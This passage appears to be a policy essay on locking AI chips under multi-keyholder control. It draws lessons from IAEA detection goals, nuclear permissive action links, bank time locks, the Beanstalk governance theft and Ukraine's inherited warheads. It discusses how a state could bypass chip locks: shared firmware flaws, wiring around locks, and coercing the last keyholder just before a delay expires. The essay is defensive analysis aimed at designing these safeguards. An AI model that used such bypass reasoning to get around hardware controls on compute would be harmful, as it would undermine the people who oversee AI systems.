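The goals can be longer for a state where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the conversion times, though the agency now plans its inspections state by state.

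These times assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and made the rest of the bomb. The equivalent assumption for governed chips would be that the state already knows how to get past the lock, so the conversion time is only the time it takes to unlock the chips. That was 100 days in the earlier chip-by-chip example, but it is close to zero if the chips share a firmware flaw. No inspection schedule is fast enough to catch the use of such a flaw, so the keyholders would have to detect the research into bypassing the lock or hope that the state acts openly.

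In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) objects that a one-month detection goal makes little sense for material that a state can convert into bomb parts in seven to ten days. Cochran considers those conversion times realistic because, by his calculation, Los Alamos took at most nine days to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. Even a ten-day goal would be too slow, because the parts would be ready before the agency's staff could report to its board and the board could report to the UN Security Council.

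Cochran is right that a detection goal as long as the conversion time leaves no time for a response. For governed chips, the goal should be the critical detection point, which was day 20 in the earlier example. That goal may be hard to meet. Cochran writes that the IAEA inspects less often than its goals require because of limited resources and resistance from member states. FDD, a Washington think tank, reported in 2017 that the agency fully met its timeliness goals in 2000 at 85% of the facilities holding direct-use material, which can be used in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation.

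### From a signal to an agreed finding

*How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection, but "detection" can mean four things. A signal is an unexpected observation, such as a missing report from a chip. It becomes a finding when someone investigates and concludes that tampering caused it. Agreement means the governments needed for a response accept the finding, and publication means everyone else hears about it.

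Inspection results take time to report and interpret. The IAEA usually sends the inspected state a preliminary statement of results within 60 days of an inspection, and it reviews its overall conclusions about each state once a year. If the keyholders' inspectors took the full 60 days, the results of an inspection on day 10 would arrive on day 70, ten days after the bypass was complete. Even if the signal comes on day 10, a three-week delay while the governments agree on what it means lowers the probability of interruption in the example from 0.52 to about 0.26.

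The lag was over a decade for the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following March. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a plausible source of anthrax, and some Western scientists accepted the explanation for years.

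In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States now had much stronger evidence than in 1980, but they raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they didn't want to damage relations with him. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1994, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published evidence that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military facility.

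So the accusation became public twelve years before Moscow admitted it was true, while the best evidence stayed private. The case is also a reason for caution about the leak calculation above, because Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior scientist defected until 1989. People in a secret programme don't decide independently whether to talk, because they share the same fears and loyalties, and most know only their own part of the work.

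The treaty had no inspectors, which made concealment easier than it should be with governed chips. But inspectors can miss what happens outside the buildings they check. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, describes how Iraq ran a large covert nuclear weapons programme, partly close to its declared nuclear research, which was under IAEA safeguards. The outside world learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

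A government that can respond alone doesn't have to wait for others to accept its finding. Israel bombed a building in Syria in September 2007 because it had concluded that the building was a nuclear reactor. The IAEA did not say that this was very likely until May 2011.

### What false alarms do to the next warning

Keyholders could save time by treating every signal as real, but nearly all of the signals would be false. When the IAEA checks whether nuclear material is missing, it usually accepts a false-alarm probability of 5% or less. If keyholders tested a data centre every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would get two or three false alarms a year. If the chance that a bypass begins in any given year is 1%, and the test has a 90% chance of catching it in its first week, only about one alarm in 290 would be real. After a few years of this, officials would have good reason to investigate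 slowly. A state planning a bypass could encourage this by first causing harmless power cuts that set off false alarms.

If a second test of the same quality gives an alarm in the same week, the probability of a real bypass rises to about 6%, and if a third does too, it rises to about 53%. These figures hold only if the false alarms are independent, which they often won't be. A fire in an electrical substation could interrupt licence renewals, stop attestation and force technicians to break seals, all on the same afternoon.

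False alarms do the most damage when governments act on them. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. Ten years later, David Cameron, then the British prime minister, asked the House of Commons to support military action after a chemical attack in Syria. He admitted that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote. Less than three weeks later, UN inspectors confirmed that the attackers had used sarin, a nerve agent.

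It would therefore make sense for keyholders to respond to weak signals with cheap steps that are easy to reverse. After a single alarm, they might send inspectors within two days and temporarily move to weekly licences, but hold back sanctions or force until there is an agreed finding. A false alarm would then cost little more than the inspectors' travel. If the government refused to let the inspectors in, the refusal would be stronger grounds for suspicion than the original alarm.

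## What have nuclear weapon locks and other time-buying safeguards achieved?

By the late 1950s, the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries that it didn't entirely trust with them. American law required American custody, but in practice that could mean a few soldiers on an ally's airfield. Around the end of 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected 15 nuclear sites in eight countries with Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. By the usual account, they found a German plane ready for take-off, carrying a working nuclear bomb and a German pilot. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb, rather than the pilot as the sentry had planned, if the plane tried to leave without permission.

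The committee called this kind of custody "fictional". It wanted a device that would stop a host country from arming the weapons. It also wanted American vehicles and equipment on hand to remove or destroy the warheads.

### What the first locks could do

The device became the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the idea in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

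1. stop a single deranged person from using a weapon
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a war
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the hardware available in 1962 would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter soldiers from using the weapons without permission. But he wrote that no lock could fully protect a seized weapon until engineers developed a way for the weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Eight days later, Kennedy ordered locks for every weapon in the NATO commands, including those held by American forces. Wiesner had estimated in his memorandum that this would cost about $23 million and be finished in August 1964. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment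 of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the highest national priority.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs of Staff order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. American soldiers had to prevent an unauthorized launch without the locks that would later help them do so.

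### Guessing the code and going around it

Some of the earliest locks were mechanical combination locks that covered the socket for an arming plug, a part the weapon needed to work. Crews were to keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes. At ten seconds a try (a made-up speed), a thief who had the weapon undisturbed could try them all in about 28 hours. Later PALs used six digits and then twelve. They also disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, which probably helped more than the extra digits. If a six-digit lock allows ten tries, the chance of guessing the code is 1 in 100,000, no matter how long the thief has.

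A thief could also wire around the lock. This was fairly easy with the early PALs, so designers buried later ones deep inside the warhead. In 1961, scientists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, started work on a system that would make the weapon unusable if anyone tampered with the lock. They had shown by 1964 that it could work, but in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had the older, mechanical locks.

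Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, who wrote a 1987 book on the subject, reported a belief that the best PALs would defeat even a thief who had the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory. The Department of Defense makes a weaker claim in *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), which describes PALs as devices that "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts from achieving a nuclear detonation". The same wording appears in the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) and its 2021 revision.

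One verb in a manual that covers many kinds of weapon isn't enough to show how strong the best locks are. But it is safer to say that locks would delay a state than that they would stop it, because a state could take a stolen bomb apart and use the plutonium or uranium in a weapon of its own design. That could take a long time, but no lock on the original weapon can prevent it. Official estimates of the delay, if there are any, are secret.

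### Guards, recovery and disablement

American planners prepared to recapture stolen weapons and never relied on a permissive action link (PAL) to keep a thief out indefinitely. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* lists five tasks for the security around a weapon: deter, detect, delay, deny and defeat. Guards who fail to keep intruders out are under orders to "take any and all actions necessary" to regain control immediately. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), an order that the department has since replaced, also called for measures to help recapture stolen weapons.

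In NATO countries, an American unit keeps custody of the weapons that allied forces would deliver. It hands one over only after a valid order arrives through both the American and the NATO chains of command. A host country that wanted to use a bomb on its own would therefore have to overcome the American soldiers first, and the United States would know about the attempt before anyone tried to bypass the lock.

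Some weapons can also be disabled. With command disablement, a person on the spot triggers a mechanism that ruins essential parts without an explosion. An active protection system destroys critical parts automatically when it senses tampering. The Department of Defense notes that neither feature is on every weapon.

Automatic disablement comes closest to what Wiesner wanted in 1962, because it works even if the thieves have killed or captured every guard. Command disablement works only if someone loyal reaches the weapon in time, but it is useful to guards who are about to lose a fight. If they can hold a bunker for fifteen minutes and disable the weapons in ten, they don't have to hold out for a rescue force that is two hours away.

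The French government may have used a much cruder method in April 1961, hurrying a nuclear test to keep the device away from rebels. Four generals had seized power in Algiers while French scientists had the device ready for a test in the Algerian Sahara. The scientists set it off on 25 April, as the revolt was collapsing. Historians disagree about how much the revolt affected the timing.

### Greece and Turkey in 1974, Incirlik in 2016

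In July 1974, Greek officers backed a coup in Cyprus and Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey were both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, later described a conflict between two unnamed NATO allies that fits this one. The US defence secretary learned that many of the tactical weapons had no permissive action links (PALs), and that some local commanders wanted the weapons. American forces reportedly moved bombs from the alert aircraft in both countries into storage. It took another two years to fit PALs to all the tactical weapons.

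Twelve years after Kennedy's order, in the kind of crisis he had in mind, the United States again depended on the people guarding the weapons. Neither country used or took a weapon, but it isn't clear that either government ever decided to try.

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Outside analysts estimated that about 50 American B61 nuclear bombs were then stored at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the plotters' fighter jets. The government cut off outside electricity to the base for about a week, and the Americans ran the base on generators. Police arrested the Turkish general who commanded it.

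There is no public evidence that the plotters tried to reach the bombs, so we can't judge from Incirlik how well the locks or vaults would have held. But it does show how close a hostile faction can get. The commander of the Turkish forces there was inside the outer fence, and when the government moved against the plotters, it also cut off power to the Americans guarding the bombs.

The coup collapsed in less than a day. Even a lock that held for 24 hours would have been enough against these plotters, since they would have lost the base before they could use a bomb. A government that stayed in power and kept the bombs would have had months or years to work on them, as Ukraine did with the Soviet weapons left on its territory after 1991.

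### Always and never

American weapons officials informally refer to the "always/never rule". The Department of Defense explains that a weapon must always detonate when the president authorises it and never otherwise. The "never" requirement includes numerical limits on accidents. Before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime under normal conditions, and one in a million in any credible accident. Engineers can test a component against fire or lightning, but they can't calculate similar odds of a clever thief detonating the weapon.

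Most ways of making unauthorised use harder also give authorised use another way to fail. American commanders resisted PALs in the 1960s partly because they feared that a lock would malfunction or that the code wouldn't arrive during a war. Wiesner replied that the lock was simple enough not to make the weapon less reliable, and that headquarters could release the codes to the American custodians in the field if necessary. Releasing them would restore the readiness the custodians had before the locks, but it would also remove much of the protection just when an enemy was most likely to overrun the base.

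Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that such a code had never been used to enable a Minuteman, which isn't quite a denial that the code was set to zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused PALs with a different set of controls. Blair's account is therefore poor evidence about the locked bombs in Europe. If it is true, though, it shows that people responsible for using a weapon may quietly defeat a lock they think will get in their way.

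The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) still requires protection against both kinds of failure, unauthorised use and the "denial of authorized use". An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with the tight control that prevents unauthorised launches.

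Multi-keyholder control has the same dilemma. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 98% chance of signing in time when a request is legitimate, and a 10% chance of giving in when a seizer demands a signature. If the keyholders decide independently, the results are:

| Signatures required | Chance that a legitimate request fails | Chance that a seizer gets enough signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
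| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |

These numbers are invented, and real keyholders would often give in together because the same threat frightened all of them. But they show why the frequency of each kind of request matters. With weekly licences, an all-of-five rule would fail about five times a year, and the operators would soon ask for a way around it.

The United States avoided most of this problem by giving the final decision to one person. The NATO procedure for a shared weapon needs two approvals, both from allies who expect to fight on the same side. Nobody has divided a PAL's codes among rival governments.

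### Bank vaults that nobody could open

American banks in the 1870s had good combination locks, so robbers went after the people who knew the combinations. On the night of 25 January 1876, masked men broke into the home of John Whittelsey, the cashier of the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts. They tied up the household and tormented him until he gave them the numbers. They then emptied the vault of more than $1 million in cash and securities.

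James Sargent, a lock maker in Rochester, New York, had recently begun selling a clockwork lock that kept a vault shut until a set hour, even for someone with the right combination. If Whittelsey's vault had had such a lock, nothing he said that night could have opened it. Time locks spread quickly in the following years, and robbers had less reason to coerce cashiers at home. Some turned to explosives, and others robbed banks during opening hours.

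Bankers worried that a stopped clock would lock them out of their own vaults, so lock makers fitted several clock movements, any one of which could release the bolt. If a lock has three movements that fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of stopping over a weekend, the chance that all three stop is one in a million. The extra movements made the vault more reliable without making it easier to rob, because robbers can't threaten a clock as they could an extra keyholder.

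A time lock doesn't help if the robbers can keep their threat secret until it opens. In December 2004, a gang in Northern Ireland held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage overnight. The officials went to work in Belfast the next day as if nothing had happened, and that evening they helped the gang take £26.5 million. The police had most of a day to respond, but they didn't know a crime was under way.

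Governed chips could use a delay like the bank's. If a signed rule change took effect only after ten days, a government that forced a keyholder to sign would still have to wait, and the other keyholders could cancel the change in the meantime. The delay would protect keyholders from a quick threat, but it would also slow honest emergency requests, and someone would have to notice that a keyholder had signed under duress.

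### The Beanstalk theft

Blockchain projects often let token holders vote on changes to the software that controls the money. Many require a waiting period so that members can spot a dangerous change and stop it or withdraw their funds.

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, normally gave its members about a week to vote, but an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after one day. On 16 April 2022, someone submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds to themselves and another to donate money to Ukraine. Both were public for about a day, and nobody stopped them. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion, used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, took the money and repaid the loan, all in a single blockchain transaction. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, of which the attacker kept close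 to $80 million.

The day's delay failed partly because nobody recognised the threat and partly because it started too early. Members could see the proposal during that day, but not a hostile majority, because the attacker didn't have one until the last few seconds. If the delay had started after the vote, members would have known for a day that someone had bought control and what that person intended to do with it. Even then, they would have needed a way to cancel the proposal. Some other blockchain projects give a named group that power.

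Someone trying to seize governed chips could exploit the same gap. A government might leave a harmless-looking rule change pending for weeks, then pressure the last keyholder to sign on the final afternoon. To prevent this, the ten-day wait in the earlier example would have to start after the last signature and restart whenever a new signature is added or a keyholder is replaced.

### The House of Lords

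Britain's House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, can delay most bills but can't block them indefinitely. The Parliament Act of 1911 let the elected House of Commons pass most public bills without the Lords' consent after about two years, or after one month for bills that deal only with taxes and spending. In 1949, a second Act shortened the two-year delay to about one year.

The most dramatic delay was to Irish Home Rule, which would have given Ireland its own parliament. The government introduced the bill in April 1912, and the Lords rejected it in January and July 1913. Meanwhile, unionists in Ulster formed a militia and smuggled in rifles, Irish nationalists also armed themselves, and dozens of British cavalry officers said they would rather leave the army than enforce Home Rule in Ulster. The bill became law in September 1914, but Britain was by then at war with Germany,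 so Parliament suspended it and it never took effect.

The delay probably changed Irish history, but each side used it to prepare for a fight rather than to find a compromise. The outcome also depended heavily on a war that almost nobody had planned for. Delaying a seizure of AI chips could similarly help whichever side prepares faster.

A less dramatic example is the nationalisation of steel. Under pressure from the Lords in 1949, the Labour government agreed not to take over the steel companies until after the next general election. This gave voters a chance to stop the takeover, but they narrowly re-elected Labour in 1950, and the takeover went ahead in 1951. More often, the delay matters because it gives the Lords something to bargain with. A government that doesn't want to lose a year accepts some of their amendments, and only seven bills became law without the Lords' consent between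 1911 and 2004.

The Commons also used the 1911 procedure to weaken the delay itself, passing the 1949 Act over the Lords' objections. The rule for changing the delay on governed chips therefore has to be at least as strict as the delay. If three of five keyholders can shorten a ten-day wait to one hour, the wait won't slow down anyone who controls three.

The 1911 Act still gives the Lords one absolute veto, over any bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years. Without it, a Commons majority could stay in power by cancelling elections. In 2005, Britain's highest court considered whether the Commons could first use the Act to remove that veto and then cancel an election. Most of the judges who addressed the question thought it could not, though Lord Bingham, the senior judge, disagreed.

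Legal safeguards such as the House of Lords' power to delay bills work only against a government that obeys the law. The Lords can't physically withhold anything from a prime minister who ignores them, whereas a lock on a chip would still be there after a coup.

### Who watches and who responds

| Safeguard | Who watches | Who responds | How long the delay lasts | Can the owner recover or destroy what is protected? |
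|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL on a weapon abroad | American custodians | Guards on site, then US forces | Secret, and depends on the model | Yes, either one |
| Bank time lock | Bank staff and police | Police | Hours, or a weekend | Police may recover some of the money |
| Beanstalk's waiting period | Any member who looked | Nobody in time | One day under the emergency rule | No recovery of the money the attacker kept |
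| House of Lords | Parliament, the press and voters | MPs and voters | About one year | Parliament can repeal the law |
| Governed chips | Keyholders and inspectors | Courts, officials, soldiers or foreign states | Unknown | Perhaps the chips, but not copied models |

Governed chips look most like the permissive action link (PAL), since both are locks on a dangerous machine that someone else may physically hold. But the United States posted its own soldiers next to its bombs. Foreign keyholders might get inspectors into another country's data centre, and the inspectors could report a seizure, but a major power is very unlikely to let foreign troops guard its chips.

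Disabling chips would also be a harder decision than disabling a warhead. The United States can send a disabled warhead back to the factory for repair, losing only one weapon in the meantime. Permanently disabling the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, would destroy $3 billion of hardware that its owners use every day. Keyholders would hesitate to do this on weak evidence, and few owners would buy chips that a false alarm could destroy. A chip that only its manufacturer could repair would be more like the warhead, as long as the manufacturer was out of the seizer's reach.

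A warhead also stays locked unless a president decides to use it, whereas AI chips have to work every day. Someone who seizes the chips may therefore find them already running under a licence, with trained staff and powerful models on site. And retaking the chips achieves less than retaking a stolen bomb, because troops cannot recover every copy of a model.

A state could also practise breaking into governed chips that it had bought, whereas no host country could buy an American bomb with a PAL and take it apart at leisure. The United States also kept the details of the lock secret, but the design of governed chips might have to be public because rival governments would want to check it for back doors.

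## What did Ukraine do with nuclear weapons it held but could not launch?

In 1991, Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its soil, but a foreign government had the codes. American planners had feared the same situation with their own bombs in NATO countries. Ukraine kept some of the weapons for almost five years before giving them all up, and there is no firm evidence that it ever got past the locks. Either the locks delayed Ukraine long enough for a settlement, or Ukraine never really wanted to break them.

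### What Ukraine had and what it lacked

*Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) counts 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukrainian silos when the Soviet Union collapsed. Of these, 130 were SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 were SS-24s with ten each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. There were also 44 long-range bombers. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) lists about 600 nuclear cruise missiles for the bombers, though other counts go above 1,000. Estimates of the tactical weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, range from about 2,600 to 2,900.

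About 30,000 troops served with the missiles. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built the SS-24s, and Khartron, a company in Kharkiv, designed missile guidance systems. Monolit, another Kharkiv company, had made some of the devices that blocked unauthorised access to Soviet missiles, so some of the people who knew those devices best now lived in Ukraine.

Ukraine didn't have the launch codes. It also had no plant to enrich uranium or build warheads, no satellites to warn of an attack, and no satellite data for aiming the missiles at new targets.

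### Four leaders and one launch order

In December 1991, most of the former Soviet republics formed a loose association, the Commonwealth of Independent States, and put the long-range nuclear weapons under a joint command. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the joint commander, Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, had the authority to order a launch. But the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were supposed to decide together, over a special telephone line.

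This rule required all four states to consent to a launch, but no technical control enforced it. A month later, Kazakhstan's president told the French foreign minister that Yeltsin had secretly given himself the right to order a strike alone in an emergency. If so, Russia had an emergency override that the other three states had never approved.

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a technical way to stop a launch from Ukrainian soil. In April 1992, Khartron's director told him that engineers couldn't add a "blocking button" without Russian cooperation. Kravchuk settled for exchanging codes with the general who commanded the missiles in Ukraine. As far as Sinovets and Budjeryn could tell, this procedure depended entirely on the general consulting Kravchuk before obeying Moscow.

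### The tactical weapons leave first

According to the Wisconsin Project's *The Soviet Nuclear Breakup*, written as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the shorter-range, or tactical, warheads had less protection against misuse. They were also much easier to move than missiles in silos. The Soviet military had quietly begun bringing tactical weapons back from other republics in the late 1980s. In autumn 1991, the American and Soviet presidents announced matching withdrawals, which made it harder for the republics to object.

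Kravchuk halted the shipments from Ukraine in February 1992, saying he had no proof that Russia was destroying the warheads. The shipments resumed in April after Yeltsin agreed to let Ukrainian representatives check that the warheads were being destroyed, and Russia had the last of the warheads by May. RFE/RL reports that local officials tried to stop the removal at a large storage base in western Ukraine. But some units still took their orders from Moscow, and the soldiers obeyed those orders.

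Moscow therefore didn't have to rely on the weaker locks for long. It took the weapons back while it still commanded the people guarding them.

### Neither side could move without the other

In April 1992, President Kravchuk claimed "administrative control" over the long-range missile forces, which meant that Ukraine paid and housed the troops while Moscow kept the ability to launch. By mid-1993, soldiers who had sworn loyalty to Ukraine were guarding the central warhead stores. In April of that year, Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister and a leading opponent of quick disarmament, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that Russia had the launch button but could not take the weapons away without using military force.

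The United States and Russia wanted Russia to be the only nuclear state to emerge from the Soviet collapse. The United States and its allies would recognize the new states only if they pledged to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which accepts only five nuclear powers. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". In return they became full parties to START, a treaty the United States had signed with the Soviet Union to cut long-range nuclear forces. Ukraine wanted that status because it put Ukraine on the same footing as Russia.

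Ukraine then claimed that it owned the weapons, although it said it didn't intend to keep them. For Kravchuk, ownership meant that other countries owed Ukraine money for the uranium and plutonium in the warheads, and protection in return for giving up the weapons. Parliament went further in November 1993, when it approved START but rejected the promise to join the NPT, and offered for the time being to give up only 42% of the warheads and 36% of the missiles.

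Upkeep of the weapons became another source of pressure. Kostenko told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that Russia had stopped servicing them to force Ukraine to hand them over. TIME magazine reported instead that Ukraine was keeping Russian engineers out. Kravchuk worried that the missiles could become more dangerous than Chernobyl, the Ukrainian nuclear plant where a reactor exploded in 1986.

### The settlement

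The United States at first made aid to Ukraine conditional on disarmament. According to *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, it realized in 1993 that this wasn't working and that giving aid first might persuade Ukraine to disarm. That October, the two countries signed agreements that allowed the funding to begin.

On 14 January 1994, Kravchuk, Yeltsin and Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia, Russia would send back fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power plants, and the United States would cover the cost. A secret annex extended the compensation to the tactical weapons that had already left Ukraine.

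Ukraine insisted on receiving fuel at the same pace as it gave up warheads, so neither side had to hand over everything first and trust the other to follow. By late 1994, Ukraine had sent 360 warheads in four trainloads, and Russia had delivered 100 tonnes of fuel.

Ukraine's parliament voted 301 to 8 in November 1994 to join the NPT. The following month, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had asked for a guarantee that others would defend it, but the United States refused to give one. The last warheads left Ukraine in May 1996, and Russia later broke its promise by invading.

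### How long would it have taken to get past the locks?

Three estimates are in circulation:

| Estimate | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 months | Senior Russian officers, reported by TIME while Ukraine was still resisting START | Deciphering the electronic codes |
| 6–18 months | Works by Martin DeWing and William Kincade, both from 1993, cited by Sinovets and Budjeryn | Gaining control over launches |
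| 12–18 months | Unnamed "Western analysts" | Breaking the codes and gaining full operational control |

The third estimate, 12–18 months, comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate*, which draws on research by George Bogden, a fellow at Columbia Law School. The article attributes the figure to unnamed analysts. Since it falls within the range that Sinovets and Budjeryn give, it may come from DeWing or Kincade. If so, there are at most two independent estimates.

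The Russian officers assumed Ukraine was already working on the codes as hard as it could, especially those for bombs and cruise missiles. They also had a reason to exaggerate, because an alarming estimate put more pressure on Ukraine to disarm.

Ukraine might not have needed the codes. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who described the Minuteman codes, thought Ukraine's easiest route was to build new guidance and blocking devices for the SS-24s. He dismissed the locks on the cruise missiles as "gimmicks designed to buy time".

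Getting past a lock wouldn't have given Ukraine a weapon that suited its needs, though. The SS-24 couldn't hit anything closer than about 2,000 to 2,700 kilometres, so most of Russia's big cities were too near. The SS-19 could reach Moscow, but its service life was due to end in 1998 and its fuel was highly toxic. The cruise missiles had the right range, but SIPRI reports that their target and guidance data had been removed, and Ukraine had no satellites to collect new data.

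Ukraine also could not have kept the warheads working indefinitely. In 1993, when inflation was already wrecking the economy, Ukraine's space agency concluded that the country could build a uranium enrichment plant, a warhead factory and a control system for the SS-24s at a total cost of about $3 billion. The foreign ministry estimated that reprocessing material from ageing warheads would later cost another $400–500 million a year.

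So the 6 to 18 months cover only part of the time Ukraine would have needed to bypass the controls. With governed chips, the gap between breaking the lock and using the chips might be much shorter, because an unlocked chip can run as soon as it has power and software.

### Did the locks buy time for diplomacy?

The simplest version of that story doesn't fit the dates, because the locks could not have held for the whole negotiation against a government determined to break them. If Ukraine had started work on the locks in April 1992, when it took administrative control, then by the estimates above it would have gained control over launches sometime between October 1992 and October 1993. The Trilateral Statement came in January 1994, and the last warheads left 28 months later.

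However, the negotiation was slow partly because there was no emergency. If the United States and Russia had seen Ukraine breaking the locks, they could have cut off aid or fuel much sooner, and Russia might have attacked. The 29 months from independence to the Trilateral Statement therefore don't show how long a response to a real attempt to break the locks would have taken.

Ukraine probably never tried to take control of the weapons. Kravchuk and Kostenko said in 2017 that the government hadn't seriously considered it, and General Anatoliy Lopata, a former chief of the general staff, said nobody had asked his staff to plan for it. All three were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier and had reputations to protect. The space agency's study shows that some officials at least looked into the cost. The Russian military and the CIA also reportedly detected Ukrainian interference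 with the control system in 1993, but Sinovets and Budjeryn found those reports hard to confirm. They think Ukraine was most likely delaying disarmament to get better terms.

Ukraine's leaders had other reasons to leave the locks alone. They wanted Western loans and a place among respectable European states. The country's nuclear power plants, which supplied about 30% of its energy, ran on Russian fuel. Many Ukrainians had turned against anything nuclear after Chernobyl. Some of the politicians who most distrusted Moscow had wanted the weapons gone since 1990, because they thought a shared nuclear force would tie Ukraine to Russia.

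The locks may still have helped indirectly. Without them, Ukraine could have become a working nuclear power as soon as its own soldiers controlled the silos, perhaps without ever formally deciding to. Because of the locks, it would have had to order a long and expensive project that other governments might discover. In December 1992, the foreign ministry said Ukraine had not tried to take control of the warheads because it didn't intend to possess nuclear weapons. This was believable only because Ukraine could own the warheads without being able to fire them.

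Volodymyr Horbulin, who became national security adviser in 1994, later said that the main obstacle to keeping the arsenal was a lack of money and time. This is some of the best evidence that delay mattered, but he was talking about turning the whole arsenal into an independent force, and getting past the locks was only one part of that.

Ukraine also gained because the locks on the weapons were imperfect. Nobody could rule out that Ukraine would break them, so the United States and Russia had a stronger reason to compensate it for giving the weapons up.

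### Should Ukraine have kept them?

In 1993, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine needed nuclear weapons because it couldn't defend itself against Russia without them and nobody else would promise to defend it. The same issue carried a reply by Steven Miller of Harvard. When someone gave Ukraine's parliament translations of both articles, members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

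Russia's invasions have made Mearsheimer's argument much more popular. Bogden's research adds evidence that some Americans thought Ukraine could have maintained a nuclear arsenal. Shortly before he became head of the CIA, James Woolsey wrote that Ukraine's military industry could support a nuclear-armed state. Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister, told Kravchuk in April 1993 that even one nuclear missile would protect Ukraine's independence.

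The replies accept much of the technical case. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, reports Budjeryn's view that Ukraine gave up a nuclear option and never had a working deterrent. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Ukraine's scientists and factories were more useful to a weapons programme than the inherited missiles. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, a report on a Harvard conference, warns that if Ukraine had kept the weapons, Western aid would have stopped and Russia would at least have tried to sabotage the programme. Russia might have invaded, and Ukraine might not be independent today.

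A working arsenal might well have deterred Russia, but Ukraine would first have had to spend perhaps a year or more visibly trying to get one, while Russia was already armed and next door. Much of the dispute is about that period. Anyone who says Ukraine should have kept the weapons has to explain how it would have survived that long. Defenders of disarmament, however, can't show that Russia would have attacked, since Yeltsin's government had serious troubles of its own.

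### How much of this carries over to governed chips?

| | Ukraine | A state that seizes governed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who guards them | Mostly its own troops by 1993 | Its own troops |
| Who knows the lock | Some of its own engineers | Its own engineers, if it designs or makes the chips |
| Use before the lock is broken | Bargaining only | Normal work until the licence expires |
| Upkeep | Depended on Russia | Probably easier, though spare parts may come from abroad |
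| Need for foreign help | Severe | Slight for a great power, larger for a small state |
| Wish to break the lock | Weak or absent | Strong, or it would not have seized them |

The last row matters most. Ukraine inherited its weapons, and many of its leaders saw them as a burden. A government that sends troops into a data centre has already shown that it wants what is inside, so Ukraine's restraint is weak evidence about what such a government would do next.

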